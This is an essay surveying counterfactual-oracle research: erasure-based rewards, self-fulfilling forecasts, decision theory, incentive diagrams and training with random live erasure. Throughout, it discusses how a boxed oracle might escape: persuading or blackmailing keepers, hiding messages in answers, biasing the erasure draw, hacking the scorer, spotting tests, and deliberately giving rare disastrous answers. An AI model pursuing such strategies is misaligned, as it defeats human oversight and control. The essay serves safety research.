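# Counterfactual oracles: how episodes, erasure and timing are meant to remove incentives to influence the past

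## Oracles, episodes and three meanings of influencing the past

A counterfactual oracle is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that answers questions and earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents the design as a way to get useful predictions from a very capable system without giving it a reason to manipulate its readers. The design belongs to a wider line of research on oracles, AI systems whose only action is to answer questions. People then decide what to do with the answers.

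Researchers call this kind of confinement boxing. It leaves the system only one output channel. Rubi and Johannes suggest in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such a narrow job might also make a system easier to align, that is, to give goals that match what people want. They count generative models, which include today's language models, as a type of oracle.

### What a box does not stop

Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that even an oracle in a perfect box can affect the world through its answers. People ask questions so they can act on the answers, so a system that controls the answers has some control over what people do. A skilled enough oracle might persuade its keepers to release it by feigning goodwill, bribing them or blackmailing them, or it might give answers whose side effects lead to its release much later. They mention informal games in which one person played the boxed AI and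 another the supervisor, and the supervisor gave in surprisingly often. Both players were human, so the games are weak evidence about machines, but they suggest that a supervisor's resolve is a poor basis for a safety case.

Nobody knows how persuasive a future system could be, so the paper assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead to its escape, and escape brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would then give that answer to any question. The paper assumes this because a design that is safe against such an oracle should also be safe against weaker ones. Even if escape seems far-fetched, an oracle with no incentive to leave its box can still have an incentive to influence the world.

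### How a reward for accuracy can reward influence

Suppose investors trust an oracle and ask it whether a company's share price will be higher in three months. If the oracle forecasts a rise, they buy, and the price goes up. If it forecasts a fall, they sell, and the price goes down. Either forecast is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true because people learn of it. Such a prediction is also called a fixed point, because the outcome it leads to is the same as the outcome predicted.

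Accuracy is a weak guide in such cases. The essay *Predicting perverse donors* imagines a donor who reads a public forecast of his gift and then gives one pound more than the forecast, up to a limit of £2,000,000. Every forecast below the limit is wrong by a pound, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy will announce £2,000,000. Predictions can also be self-defeating. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, describes a teacher who warns a student of failure, which leads the student to work harder and pass. He adds that it is often hard to know in advance whether a forecast will be self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

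A little mathematics shows where the incentive comes from. Forecasters' rewards usually follow a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. The standard example is the quadratic rule. Write F for the quantity in question and o for the forecast; the reward is −(F − o)², so a perfect forecast earns zero and a worse one earns less. Its expected value splits into two parts:

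E[−(F − o)²] = −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)²

The first part is the variance of the outcome, or how widely it scatters around its average. If the report does not affect the outcome, the forecaster controls only the second part, which is best when o equals E[F], so reporting a higher or lower number can only lose reward.

The proviso fails for the share price. Let F be 1 if the price is higher in three months and 0 if it is not, so that o is the reported probability of a rise. Rubi and Johannes imagine a question with two self-confirming answers, 80% and 30%, and their figures fit this case. Suppose a published 80% attracts just enough buyers to make a rise 80% likely, while a published 30% deters enough of them to make it 30% likely. Each forecast is then exactly right once it is public, so the second part of the formula is zero for both. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for 80% and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21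 for 30%, which makes the expected rewards −0.16 and −0.21. An oracle that maximises expected reward will therefore publish 80% and move the market, only because one future is easier to forecast than the other.

Rubi and Johannes worry that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence, though this is conjecture. They also give two reasons to think the ordinary case is milder. First, people who hear that their plans will end badly tend to change them, so a forecast that stays accurate after it is published will usually describe an outcome its audience finds acceptable. A forecast of a falling market is an exception, since each investor does well to sell. Second, a system may learn to report its honest estimate without searching for the report that scores best, and such a system has no preference between 80% and 30%. Rubi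 and Johannes see some reason to expect this, because honest reporting is the simpler policy and scores just as well in training, where forecasts do not affect outcomes. The quadratic rule therefore rewards influence, but whether a given oracle pursues that reward depends on what it learned in training.

The oracle could choose whichever self-confirming forecast is better for people, but only if it knew what is good for people and cared about it, and the difficulty of ensuring that is what led researchers to oracles in the first place. Levmore, who writes about financial markets, not AI, points towards another remedy. He argues that a forecaster's skill shows only when nobody knows the forecast, everybody ignores it, or the event would have happened regardless. Armstrong and O'Rourke build the first of these conditions into the reward through a random event called erasure, which hides the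 answer from people and sends it to an automatic scorer.

### Episodes, horizons and myopia

The prediction horizon is the time between an answer and when someone measures the predicted quantity. For the share price, it is three months. An episode is the span from the question to the last event that affects the reward for answering it, and it can outlast the horizon. If the exchange corrects its closing prices a week later and the scorer uses the corrected figure, that week is part of the episode.

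Episodes can overlap. An oracle that receives one such question a day will have about ninety unresolved predictions at any moment, and today's answer might move a price that some of the others depend on. Whether the oracle has a reason to exploit this depends on whether it is myopic, that is, concerned only with the reward of the current episode.

Rubi and Johannes describe two alternatives, both of which score the oracle on all the questions it will ever receive. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, and can use its answers to bring that stream about. An oracle that minimises its total error does best if people stop asking. Either might give a worse answer now to influence the questions it will face later. Armstrong and O'Rourke also worry that a series of answers, each harmless by itself, could add up to an escape, so they want a reward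 that covers only the next output.

Myopia does not remove the incentive to influence the share price. The oracle that publishes 80% because 80% scores better may care only about the current episode, since its influence and its reward both fall within that episode. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it also lacks this incentive, because it chooses its prediction without regard to any effect or implication of making it.

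### Choices that are linked without a cause

So far every influence has been causal, running from forecast to buyers to price. Some disputes about oracles concern a different link, between the choices of systems that reason alike, and draw on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, summarize the main theories as questions an agent asks itself. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent asks which act would cause the best outcome. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it asks which act would be the best news to hear that it had taken. Under functional decision theory (FDT), their own proposal, it asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best result, given that every copy of the procedure gives the same output. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai (2009) first described in *Towards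 a New Decision Theory*, also treats the choice as settling what every copy does, but the agent also fixes its policy before taking in its evidence.

The theories lead to different choices when an agent plays against its twin. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two agents who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000; if only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent reasons that it cannot affect its twin and that defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so it defects. Its twin does the same, and each receives $1,000. An FDT agent considers only the two cases in which both agents reach the same conclusion, so it cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, because its cooperating is evidence that the twin will too.

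In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has already decided what to put in a closed box. She put in $1,000,000 if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would also take an open box holding $1,000. A CDT agent takes both, because its choice cannot change what is in the closed box. EDT and FDT agents take only the closed box. Agents who take one box average $990,000, and those who take both average $11,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor is merely paying people to be irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she responds to the act she foresees, not the reasoning behind it, so anyone can collect the money by predictably taking one box. The dispute is unsettled.

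EDT and FDT agents sometimes choose differently, and the difference matters for oracles. If a bodily lesion caused both a love of smoking and cancer, an EDT agent would refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it had the lesion. An FDT agent would smoke because a lesion, unlike an earlier oracle of the same make, does not contain a copy of anyone's reasoning.

UDT goes furthest, and the usual illustration is the thought experiment in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Paying now gains you nothing, because the coin has already landed. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, while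 refusing was worth nothing. According to the wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents refuse when Omega asks, although before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. A UDT agent pays, because it still gives weight to the branch in which the coin came up heads.

One reader replied to Nesov by proposing a second being, as trustworthy as Omega, that gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If you might meet either one, then with Nesov's dollar amounts, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the second being is below about a third. An updateless agent must therefore estimate which predictors and payers it is likely to face, including ones it never ends up meeting.

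### Three things that "influencing the past" can mean

No oracle in these debates sends anything backwards in time. Writers use the phrase, or phrases like it, for three separate things.

An oracle may act now to make one of its earlier, unresolved predictions come true. For example, on 1 March it predicts that a company's shares will trade at $120 on 1 June. On 1 May someone asks it about the company's new product, and it gives a glowing answer so that investors will push the share price up to $120.

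An oracle may treat its own choice as evidence about what similar oracles did before it, and choose the answer that suggests they did what benefits it. Suppose an oracle answering on Friday will score higher if an identical oracle biased its answer slightly upwards on Monday. Friday's oracle biases its own answer upwards, because doing so is evidence that Monday's oracle did the same.

A later AI may reward an earlier oracle for a message that led to that AI being built sooner. For example, an oracle might hide a hint in a forecast, and the hint might help engineers finish a powerful AI a year early. That AI could then find the oracle's unresolved prediction and make it come true.

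An oracle gains from propping up an old forecast only if the reward from one episode counts while it answers in another, so that case tests whether episodes are separate. Shading an answer to get good news about Monday tests the assumption of causal reasoning, because an oracle that considers only what its answer causes has no reason to do it. The bargain with a later AI depends on that AI's power over whatever the scorer will measure, so it tests whether outcomes are beyond any later agent's control. The same question applies to whole series of oracles with overlapping horizons.

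## The case for erasure: reward the oracle only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rorke assume the worst case, in which some answer would free the oracle. They remove the reward for giving that answer instead of trying to stop the oracle from finding it. The oracle earns nothing whenever people read its answer, so an answer that manipulates its readers earns no more than any other.

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an early version of the paper, Armstrong (2017) recasts the escape as a spying problem. Alice questions the oracle, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything Alice sees. Eve wants a secret key, and the oracle gets the highest possible reward if she learns it. The key stands for the argument that would persuade Alice to open the box, and Eve stands for Alice as she would be after hearing it. Nobody knows how to model a perfectly persuasive argument, but it is easy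 to say whether a message has reached an eavesdropper. Alice doesn't know how long the key is, so she can't be sure that any answer is too short to contain it. The erasure design lets the oracle put the key in its answer but is meant to remove any incentive to do so.

### What happens in each kind of episode

Suppose Alice asks on 1 March for a company's closing share price on 1 June, and the erasure rate ε is 1%. The oracle writes a number into a store inside its box. A random draw then determines whether anyone will see it.

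In 99 episodes out of 100, the draw comes out as "read". The system immediately gives the oracle a reward of zero, shuts it down, and ends the episode. Alice and Eve see the number only after that. If it contains the key, Eve now has it, but she can't change the oracle's reward for the episode, which is already fixed at zero.

In the remaining episode the number stays in the box. Alice and Eve never see it, and the oracle has no further contact with the outside world. When the market closes on 1 June, an automatic system takes the price from a source Alice specified when she asked the question. It compares the price with the stored number, gives the oracle its score as a reward and ends the episode. Here the oracle's reward does depend on what happens in the world, but its answer had no way to reach the world.

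A read episode must close before Alice reads the number. If it were still open, Eve could use the key to raise the oracle's reward. After an erasure, Alice should also wait before asking the same question again. If she asks again a minute later, the oracle's forecasts will describe a world in which she gets its answer a minute late.

### Why the honest forecast earns the most

Let E be the event of erasure, and let I_E be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. As before, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The reward is

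R = I_E · S(F, o)

and its expected value is

E[R] = P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]

The oracle cannot change P(E), which is just the erasure rate, so it does best by making the second factor as large as possible. That factor covers erased episodes only. The oracle therefore has no stake in E(F), the average outcome over all episodes, and cares only about E(F | E), the average outcome when nobody reads its answer. And when nobody reads the answer, the answer cannot move the outcome:

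E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o

A proper scoring rule needs exactly this, that the report leaves the outcome alone. So the best answer is o = E(F | E).

With erasure, the oracle no longer gains by giving either of the two self-confirming forecasts, 80% and 30%. Suppose the share price has a 55% chance of rising if the forecast stays hidden. In an erased episode, the quadratic rule then gives an average reward of −0.2475 for an answer of 55%, and about −0.31 for either 80% or 30%. The self-confirming answers score worse because there are no buyers to make them true. The key doesn't help the oracle either, since it is a bad forecast in an erased episode and gets zero reward in a read episode, as every answer does.

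The oracle has a reason to be honest only because it must choose its answer before it knows whether the episode will be erased. Its choice affects its reward only in the rare erased episodes, so it answers every question as if the episode will be erased. If it knew that its answer would be read, it would have no reason to be honest, because every answer would earn zero.

Armstrong gives a recipe for a whole family of suitable scoring rules. Take any smooth curve g that bends upwards everywhere, and set

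S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

If the true expectation is m, the expected score is the height at m of the tangent to the curve at o. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so the expected score is highest when o equals m, where it equals g(m). With g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)², which is the quadratic rule plus F². The extra term doesn't change the oracle's best answer as long as the oracle has no influence over F.

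The choice of scoring rule matters when the oracle also chooses what to forecast. Suppose Alice asks which of three firms will win a contract and how likely that firm is to win, and the firms' true chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the oracle reports the chance honestly, the rule with g(o) = o² gives an average reward of 0.25, 0.09 or 0.04, depending on which firm it names, so it names the firm most likely to win. The plain quadratic rule gives −0.25, −0.21 or −0.16, so the oracle would name the firm least likely to win, because that firm's failure is the easiest to predict. Armstrong therefore requires g to be increasing for questions of this kind.

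One erasure can also cover a whole list of questions. The reward is then

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ))

When erasure happens, all the answers stay hidden, so none of them can affect the outcomes. The oracle then maximises the sum by getting each forecast right. This only works if the questions share a single draw. With separate draws, Alice might read a forecast of the oil price while the forecast for an airline's shares stayed hidden, and the oracle could distort the first to help the second come true. Sharing the draw lets Alice get as much information as she wants from one episode. The paper's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick from a short list of answers that Alice has judged safe.

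### The arrow that erasure cuts

A graph can represent the same argument. Its four nodes are the answer, the reading of the answer, the outcome and the score. Arrows run from the answer to the reading, from the reading to the outcome, and from the outcome to the score. Another arrow runs directly from the answer to the score, because the scorer compares the answer with the outcome. The answer can therefore raise the score either by matching the outcome or by influencing readers in a way that makes the outcome match the answer.

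When the answer is erased, nobody reads it, so it cannot influence the outcome through its readers. The oracle can then raise its score only by being accurate. In episodes where people do read the answer, it can influence the outcome, but the reward is fixed at zero, so neither the answer nor the outcome affects the score.

Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, and several colleagues have used graphs of this sort, which they call causal influence diagrams, to work out what a system has reason to influence. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), they say that a system has an "intervention incentive" on a variable if being able to set that variable would raise the best reward it could expect. A graph allows such an incentive if a path of arrows still leads from the variable to the reward after one deletes the arrows that bring the system information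 it has no use for. An ordinary question-answering system has both a reason to influence the world and the means, because one path leads from the state of the world to its reward and another from its answer to the state of the world.

On this analysis, erasure prevents the oracle from having both a reason and a way to influence the world in the same episode. It would gain from the world moving towards its answer only when the answer is erased, but it can influence the world only when the answer is read.

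Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the design differently. Their diagram contains two copies of the world, an actual one in which people read the answer and a counterfactual one in which nobody does. Only the counterfactual copy affects the reward, so the incentive to influence the actual world disappears. The two diagrams seem to conflict over whether an oracle in an erased episode still has an incentive without the means to act on it. This apparent conflict comes mostly from how "incentive" is defined. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) points out that a system can have an intervention incentive on things it could never bring about. For example, a chess program would always have one on its opponent's immediate resignation. The paper proposes a narrower notion, the control incentive, to capture what actually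 shapes a system's decisions. An oracle in an erased episode cannot use its answer to influence the outcome, so under the narrower definition the remaining incentive should disappear too.

The graphs show that erasure removes the incentive if they include every path that exists, but a designer can miss some. *Understanding Agent Incentives* itself mentions that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. A complete graph of that game would need an arrow from the player to the software, which no designer would have drawn.

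### What the argument takes for granted

The derivation treated P(E) as a constant. If the answer can affect the draw, P(E) becomes P(E | o), and the oracle has a new way to raise its reward. Under the quadratic rule the score is never above zero, and a read episode gives a reward of exactly zero. Being read is therefore the best outcome for an oracle that faces any uncertainty. In the share-price example, the honest forecast scores −0.2475 in an erased episode, or about −0.0025 on average with an erasure rate of 1%. An answer that somehow reduced the chance of erasure to zero would score zero. An oracle that maximises reward will choose that answer, even though the difference is tiny. Alice will then always read an answer chosen for its effect on the draw, and the oracle will have no incentive to make it accurate.

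Whether the oracle would rather have its answer erased or read depends on the scoring scale. *Understanding Agent Incentives* describes a version in which the reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 when people read it. An oracle that expects to be right nine times out of ten averages 0.8 in erased episodes and would prefer erasure, while one that expects to be right three times out of ten averages −0.4 and would prefer to be read. A designer can shift the balance by adding a constant to every score in erased episodes, which leaves the best forecast unchanged as long as the draw that decides on erasure is independent. But no single constant makes the oracle indifferent on every question, because some questions are harder than others. One participant in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* remarks that an omniscient AI would bring about whichever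 branch it preferred. The safest arrangement is presumably to make the draw only after the oracle has committed to an answer, using a physical random source that it can neither reach nor predict.

The automatic scorer must also be secure, because an answer that could tamper with it could manipulate the reward without any human reading the answer. The reward must also stay within the episode. An oracle that counted rewards from later episodes could answer every question with the key, accept zeros and bad scores, and wait for Eve to read the key and set the oracle free. Ending each episode before Alice reads the answer removes that later reward from the formula, but the argument still assumes that the oracle has no goals outside the formula.

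One critic in the same discussion said that conditions like these suggest the design is trying to out-engineer a superintelligence, which needs to find only one corner case that the designers forgot. Another participant replied that this is true of AI safety in general. The critic answered that the better proposals rest on some insight that makes the system less likely to work against its designers at all. That seems a little harsh, because erasure does rest on such an insight. As long as the conditions hold, manipulation gains the oracle no reward, so it has no incentive to resist. The objection is stronger against the conditions themselves, because an oracle would still gain by biasing the draw or corrupting the scorer, and a very capable system would look for ways to do so.

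### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong illustrates the design with a small neural network that has one hidden layer of 128 units. In each episode, the network forecast the profit of one company chosen at random from 26 fictional companies, named A to Z. Company A made 23 on average, B made 22, and so on down to Z, which lost 2. Each company's actual profit varied around its average with a standard deviation of 1.

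If erasure hid the forecast, the company made its normal profit x. If the forecast p became public, it changed the profit to

0.7x + 0.6p

If a company would normally make 6, a network that has learned to predict erased episodes answers 6, which is correct when the episode is erased. If that answer is published, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, and the forecast is 1.8 too low. The self-confirming answer solves p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives 10.5. Armstrong comments that the oracle can never forecast a published profit correctly unless the profit is zero, which is true if the oracle reports the normal profit. An oracle that accounted for its own influence could publish 10.5 and be exactly right.

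The network learned only from erased episodes. Armstrong tracked two errors during training, both measured as the average squared difference between forecast and profit. The error in erased episodes fell as training went on. The error for public forecasts started lower, because publishing a forecast moves the profit towards it and so gives even a random guess a smaller error, but it never fell below a certain level.

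The formulas explain both features. An untrained network that answers close to zero has a squared error of about 168 in erased episodes and about 82 in public ones, where the profit is only 0.7x. A perfectly trained network gets the erased error down to 1, which comes from the random scatter in the profits. Its public error cannot go below about 15.5 on average, because the public profit falls about 30% short of a correct forecast of the normal profit, and for the richest companies that is a large miss. More training cannot help, since the network is giving the answer that its training rewards.

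The experiment confirms that a learner which sees only erased outcomes will learn to predict erased outcomes, and it shows how far such predictions can be from what happens once people read them. It provides very little evidence about incentives, because the network, which had 128 hidden units, had no model of its readers, no plans and no answer that could free it. It would not have tried to manipulate anyone under any scoring rule. In the discussion *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?*, one commenter reduces the design to the training rule that a model's output must never influence the labels it learns from. Another replies that a superintelligent model could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling prophecies exist, even if it had never encountered one in training. The experiment cannot settle whether such a model would then use them.

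### A forecast of a world that did not happen

The gap between 6 and 7.8 also underlies an objection to the whole approach. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) argues that once someone has asked a question and read the answer, the assumption that nobody would read it is plainly false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the oracle has described a situation that differs from the real one. Heitzig says people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them, so that influence is not a fault to remove. He would rather ask what will happen once someone has read the answer.

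As Heitzig admits, that question can have several self-confirming answers, like the 80% and 30% above, and an oracle that picks one is making a decision that nobody asked it to make. The erased forecast avoids this problem because the question of what would happen if nobody heard from the oracle has only one answer.

How much the objection matters depends on what people want to know. An investor whose own trades are too small to move the market loses almost nothing by getting a forecast that assumes nobody reads it, provided that few others get it too. Such a forecast may also be well suited to warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, people who ask about future risks want predictions that fail to come true because somebody acted on them. "The dam will burst in May if nobody hears this forecast" is still a useful answer if people hear it and repair the dam. But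 if a whole market follows the oracle, a forecast of what the price would be if nobody read it can mislead every investor, and the oracle has no incentive to correct for this.

### Prediction without a reward

In 2019 Armstrong restated the design without any reward or utility function, after the AI researcher Paul Christiano had asked whether a simple sequence predictor could do the same job. The predictor sees a history h of past observations and its own past predictions, and has to predict the next observation. On some occasions erasure hides its prediction, and the history then contains a special symbol, e. The counterfactual version always gives the best prediction for the history he, that is, for the history with the erasure symbol added, whether or not erasure has really happened. If no information leaks out, the next observation y is then independent of the prediction p:

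P(y | h, e, p) = P(y | h, e, p′) for any two predictions p and p′

This is the same independence as before, applied to the sequence. An ordinary predictor's output is released into the world, so it has to look for a self-confirming prediction, and nobody can say in advance where it will find one without understanding the world very well. The counterfactual predictor's task has no such feedback loop. The distance between its predictions with and without the symbol e also measures how strongly the oracle's words could sway the outcome. For the company that normally makes 6, the predictions would be 6 and 10.5, a difference that should make readers careful.

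Armstrong also ran a toy simulation of the idea. Predictions lay between −5 and 5, and each published prediction shifted the outcome that followed. Two predictions, −2 and 4, were self-confirming, and a narrow range around 2.5 represented cheating by hacking the set-up to get a perfect score. One learner tried 101 possible outputs and kept the best one. It found the cheating output and kept choosing it. Another learner ignored its own influence and reported the average of all past outcomes. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it drifted to 4, where the outcomes were so noisy that its average squared error was 16, and in the rest it got stuck at −5.

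The counterfactual learner used the same averaging, but only over the one turn in ten in which erasure replaced its output with a zero. It quickly settled on 1, the average outcome when a zero is published. The cheat didn't help it, because the cheat only works when it is published. This learner differed from the one that drifted only in the data it used, so the simulation isolates the effect of erasure better than the company experiment does. Its answer had the usual drawback that publishing it changed the outcome, which then averaged 2.

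*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using a conditional prediction, which might make actual erasure unnecessary. Users of its "Scientist AI", a proposed system that predicts and explains but pursues no goals, would ask for the probability of an event assuming that the system's output is deleted at once. The paper warns that if this assumption contradicts everything in the training data, the conditional probability is undefined, and any number could pass as correct. As a safeguard, a second copy of the system could judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would be harmful, without changing the answer.

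*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* takes a different approach but meets the same gap. Its oracle chooses its answers inside a model of the world, called the planning world, in which people always look at a blank screen. In the real world they always see the answer, so none are lost to erasure. But the model has to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen, and the real world never provides an example. On this view, Armstrong and O'Rorke's random erasures are a form of exploration, meaning actions taken partly for the data they yield, because they provide real observations of what happens when people don't get an answer. The paper suggests that a more sophisticated learner might not need random erasures if it used records of times when people got the answer to some other question, which told them as little about the present one as a blank screen would.

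## The case for erasure as a training method

So far we have assumed that the oracle already maximises whatever reward its designers write down. Engineers cannot build such a system directly. They train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, and the resulting model may or may not pursue the reward in the formula. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai therefore interpret erasure in terms of training, as the random choice of which live questions the model learns from.

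### Learning from a random sample of live questions

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the design in machine learning terms. The model trains on erased episodes, while in read episodes people use its answer and it learns nothing.

Dai wants the training to be supervised. Supervised training compares each answer with a label, the correct answer, and changes the model to reduce the gap between them, called the loss. For Alice's question of 1 March, the label is the closing price on 1 June. Reinforcement learning instead gives the model only a reward, and strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward. If the model once got a high reward by taking control of the reward signal, training would strengthen that behaviour too.

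The oracle must not influence the label, so its answer stays in a protected store until the label exists. People may see the question, and often must, since somebody has to produce the label. The oracle never stops learning, so it can adjust when the world changes, but Dai warns that a model built with the methods of the time might perform very badly, perhaps even malignly, while it adjusts. A random draw picks the training episodes.

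Dai relies on Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* for the random draw. The essay starts from ordinary practice, in which engineers collect and label data, train a model on them and put the model to use. The world may later change so that the data no longer resemble it, or the model may have learned a coincidence in the data that doesn't hold elsewhere. Ideally, engineers would keep training the model while it is in use, on a random sample of the cases it faces. The sample would be a small fraction of those cases, because labelling every case by hand would cost too much.

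In Christiano's version, counterfactual oversight, the labels are human judgements. Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft replies to complaints. In 99 cases out of 100, the insurer sends the draft. In the remaining case, a clerk who hasn't seen the draft writes a reply from scratch, which becomes the label. The insurer chooses these cases at random, and only after the model has written its draft. If the insurer instead set aside all the letters from January for training, the model could learn to take more care with letters dated January.

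Let x be everything the model can observe when it answers, and T the event that the episode becomes a training episode. The draw is unpredictable to the model if

P(T | x) = ε for every x

and it follows from Bayes' rule that

P(x | T) = P(x | not T)

The model therefore receives the same mixture of questions in training as in use, and because the model is also the same, it gives the same mixture of answers. This is what Christiano means by a "formal guarantee" that a model that behaves well in training will behave well in use.

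He thinks most projects could use a less demanding method, and he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random-number generator to pick their training cases. He is interested in extreme cases. If a nearly perfect solution exists for very powerful systems and takes little extra effort, he is less worried that supervised learning will break down as models improve, whether or not anyone uses it.

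### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the model's answers, but not how accurate they remain once people have read them. In Armstrong's experiment with 26 companies, publishing a correct forecast was enough to make it wrong.

Within that limit, live training with random erasure can separate policies that historical data can't. As Rubi and Johannes point out, an oracle trained on historical data could learn any of several policies that fit the data equally well. One policy might forecast what will really happen, with the oracle's own influence included, and another what would happen if nobody read the forecast. The two give the same answers on records from before the oracle existed, but random erasure makes their errors differ. For the company that normally makes 6, the first policy answers about 10.5. When erasure hides that answer, the profit comes out near 6 and the average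 squared error is about 21, compared with 1 for an answer of 6. Training then pushes the model towards the second policy.

Rare disastrous answers are harder to catch in training. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains something disastrous, such as the argument that persuades Alice to open the box. Over 100,000 questions at an erasure rate of 1%, the model would give about ten such answers, nearly all of them in the 99,000 episodes that people read. The chance that the 1,000 training episodes contain none is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. Finding none in 1,000 training episodes would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in 1,000, which would still allow nearly 300 disastrous answers among the ones people read.

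This is tolerable for ordinary mistakes, because later training corrects them. A disastrous answer scores very badly if erasure hides it, but 99 times out of 100, a person reads the first such answer before any is scored.

The model might also give such an answer on purpose, if it has picked up a goal in training that a successful escape would serve. The reward formula doesn't protect against a model that pursues something other than the reward. Such a model wouldn't need to know which kind of episode it was in. It could work out that people read 99 of every 100 answers, and that one success might be enough because nobody may be able to retrain it afterwards.

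Christiano made a similar complaint in the discussion of Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a call for good questions to put to oracles. He wanted an argument that training will find a model with the desired property, which he called reasoning from selection, rather than an argument that the model won't manipulate because manipulation doesn't raise the reward. His guarantee is roughly an argument from selection, and it covers typical behaviour much better than the worst case.

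### When the model can guess the draw

The guarantee also holds only if the model cannot predict the draw. Today's language models sometimes recognise artificial tests, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how they will behave in use.

Erasure copes well with the usual form of test recognition, in which a model notices that a test differs from real work. A purpose-written test can differ in its wording, its stakes or small details that its author never noticed. An erased question is a real question, and the draw that selects it for erasure happens only after the model answers. Even a model that is very good at spotting tests would therefore have to treat every question alike.

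This protection is lost wherever people let the content of a question affect the draw. A hospital might ask during an outbreak which wards will run out of beds, and its managers might exempt urgent questions from erasure because they don't want to lose the answers. For those questions, P(T | x) is then zero. The model can probably tell from the wording that a question is urgent, and its behavior on urgent questions is never checked in training. Questions that take decades to resolve have the same weakness in practice, because no label arrives in time to train the model.

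A predictable random-number generator would be a subtler leak, and the more capable the model, the harder it is to be sure it hasn't found a pattern. Any sandbox training before release is also an ordinary test, with the usual clues that it is a test. Passing it doesn't secure Christiano's guarantee, which applies only to questions that were subject to the live draw.

### Zero reward or no lesson

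Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula gives the oracle a reward of zero in every read episode. Michaël Trazzi, a commenter on the design, objected that a learner would collect a long history of questions, predictions and zeros, which might mislead it so badly that it never learned anything. Dai replied that the training procedure could skip those episodes. Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem, and added that Armstrong seemed to think the zeros amounted to skipping or at worst slowed learning down.

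Who is right depends on how the learner uses its rewards. In the example of the share price that has a 55% chance of rising if nobody reads the forecast, a learner that kept whichever answer had earned the highest reward would settle on one that people happened to read. A read episode scores zero, while the quadratic rule gives any hidden forecast short of certainty a score below zero. A learner that averaged its rewards would eventually find the honest forecast, because the draw that decides whether a forecast is read doesn't depend on the answer. But the average advantage of answering 55% instead of 80% would shrink from 0.0625 to 0.000625, which is hard to detect in noisy rewards.

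This difficulty does not arise in supervised learning. Each update depends on the slope of the score, which is how much the score would change if the forecast were slightly different. A score fixed at zero has no slope, so an episode in which someone reads the forecast does not change the model. Armstrong's view is correct for this kind of learner, while Trazzi's warning applies to learners that treat the zero as a result to learn from.

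Trazzi also worried that an oracle might stumble on a message that persuades people to release it early in training, when it answers more or less at random and people read almost everything it writes. If the chance of that were comparable to the erasure rate, it might happen before the oracle had learned much. Another commenter thought the chance of finding such a message by accident was infinitesimal and saw nothing in training that would push a model towards one.

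Dai suggested training the model on existing data until it was useful, and only then using live erasures to keep it up to date. Trazzi accepted that this should work, but he thought it left little that was original, because the model would learn in a sandbox and then go into use with its parameters more or less fixed. Dai answered that a fixed model falls behind a changing world and keeps any false patterns it learned in the sandbox. Live erasure is meant to catch both faults without letting anyone read an answer before the model has learned from it.

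### Tampering with the scorer

Dai claimed in the original post that an oracle could not cheat if its answer in a training episode went only to a secure program that measured a simple distance. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thought this assumed too much, because a physical machine computes the loss and the oracle's output can affect that machine. He argued that relying on a scorer that is very hard to hack has the same problem as boxing, because the designers are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

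Dai first replied that the risk must at least be much smaller, because the answer would go into a memory buffer with minimal processing and the scorer would only compare it with a label that arose independently. Training usually works by gradient descent, which nudges the model's parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss. Christiano instead said that this process would not optimise for hacking the scorer.

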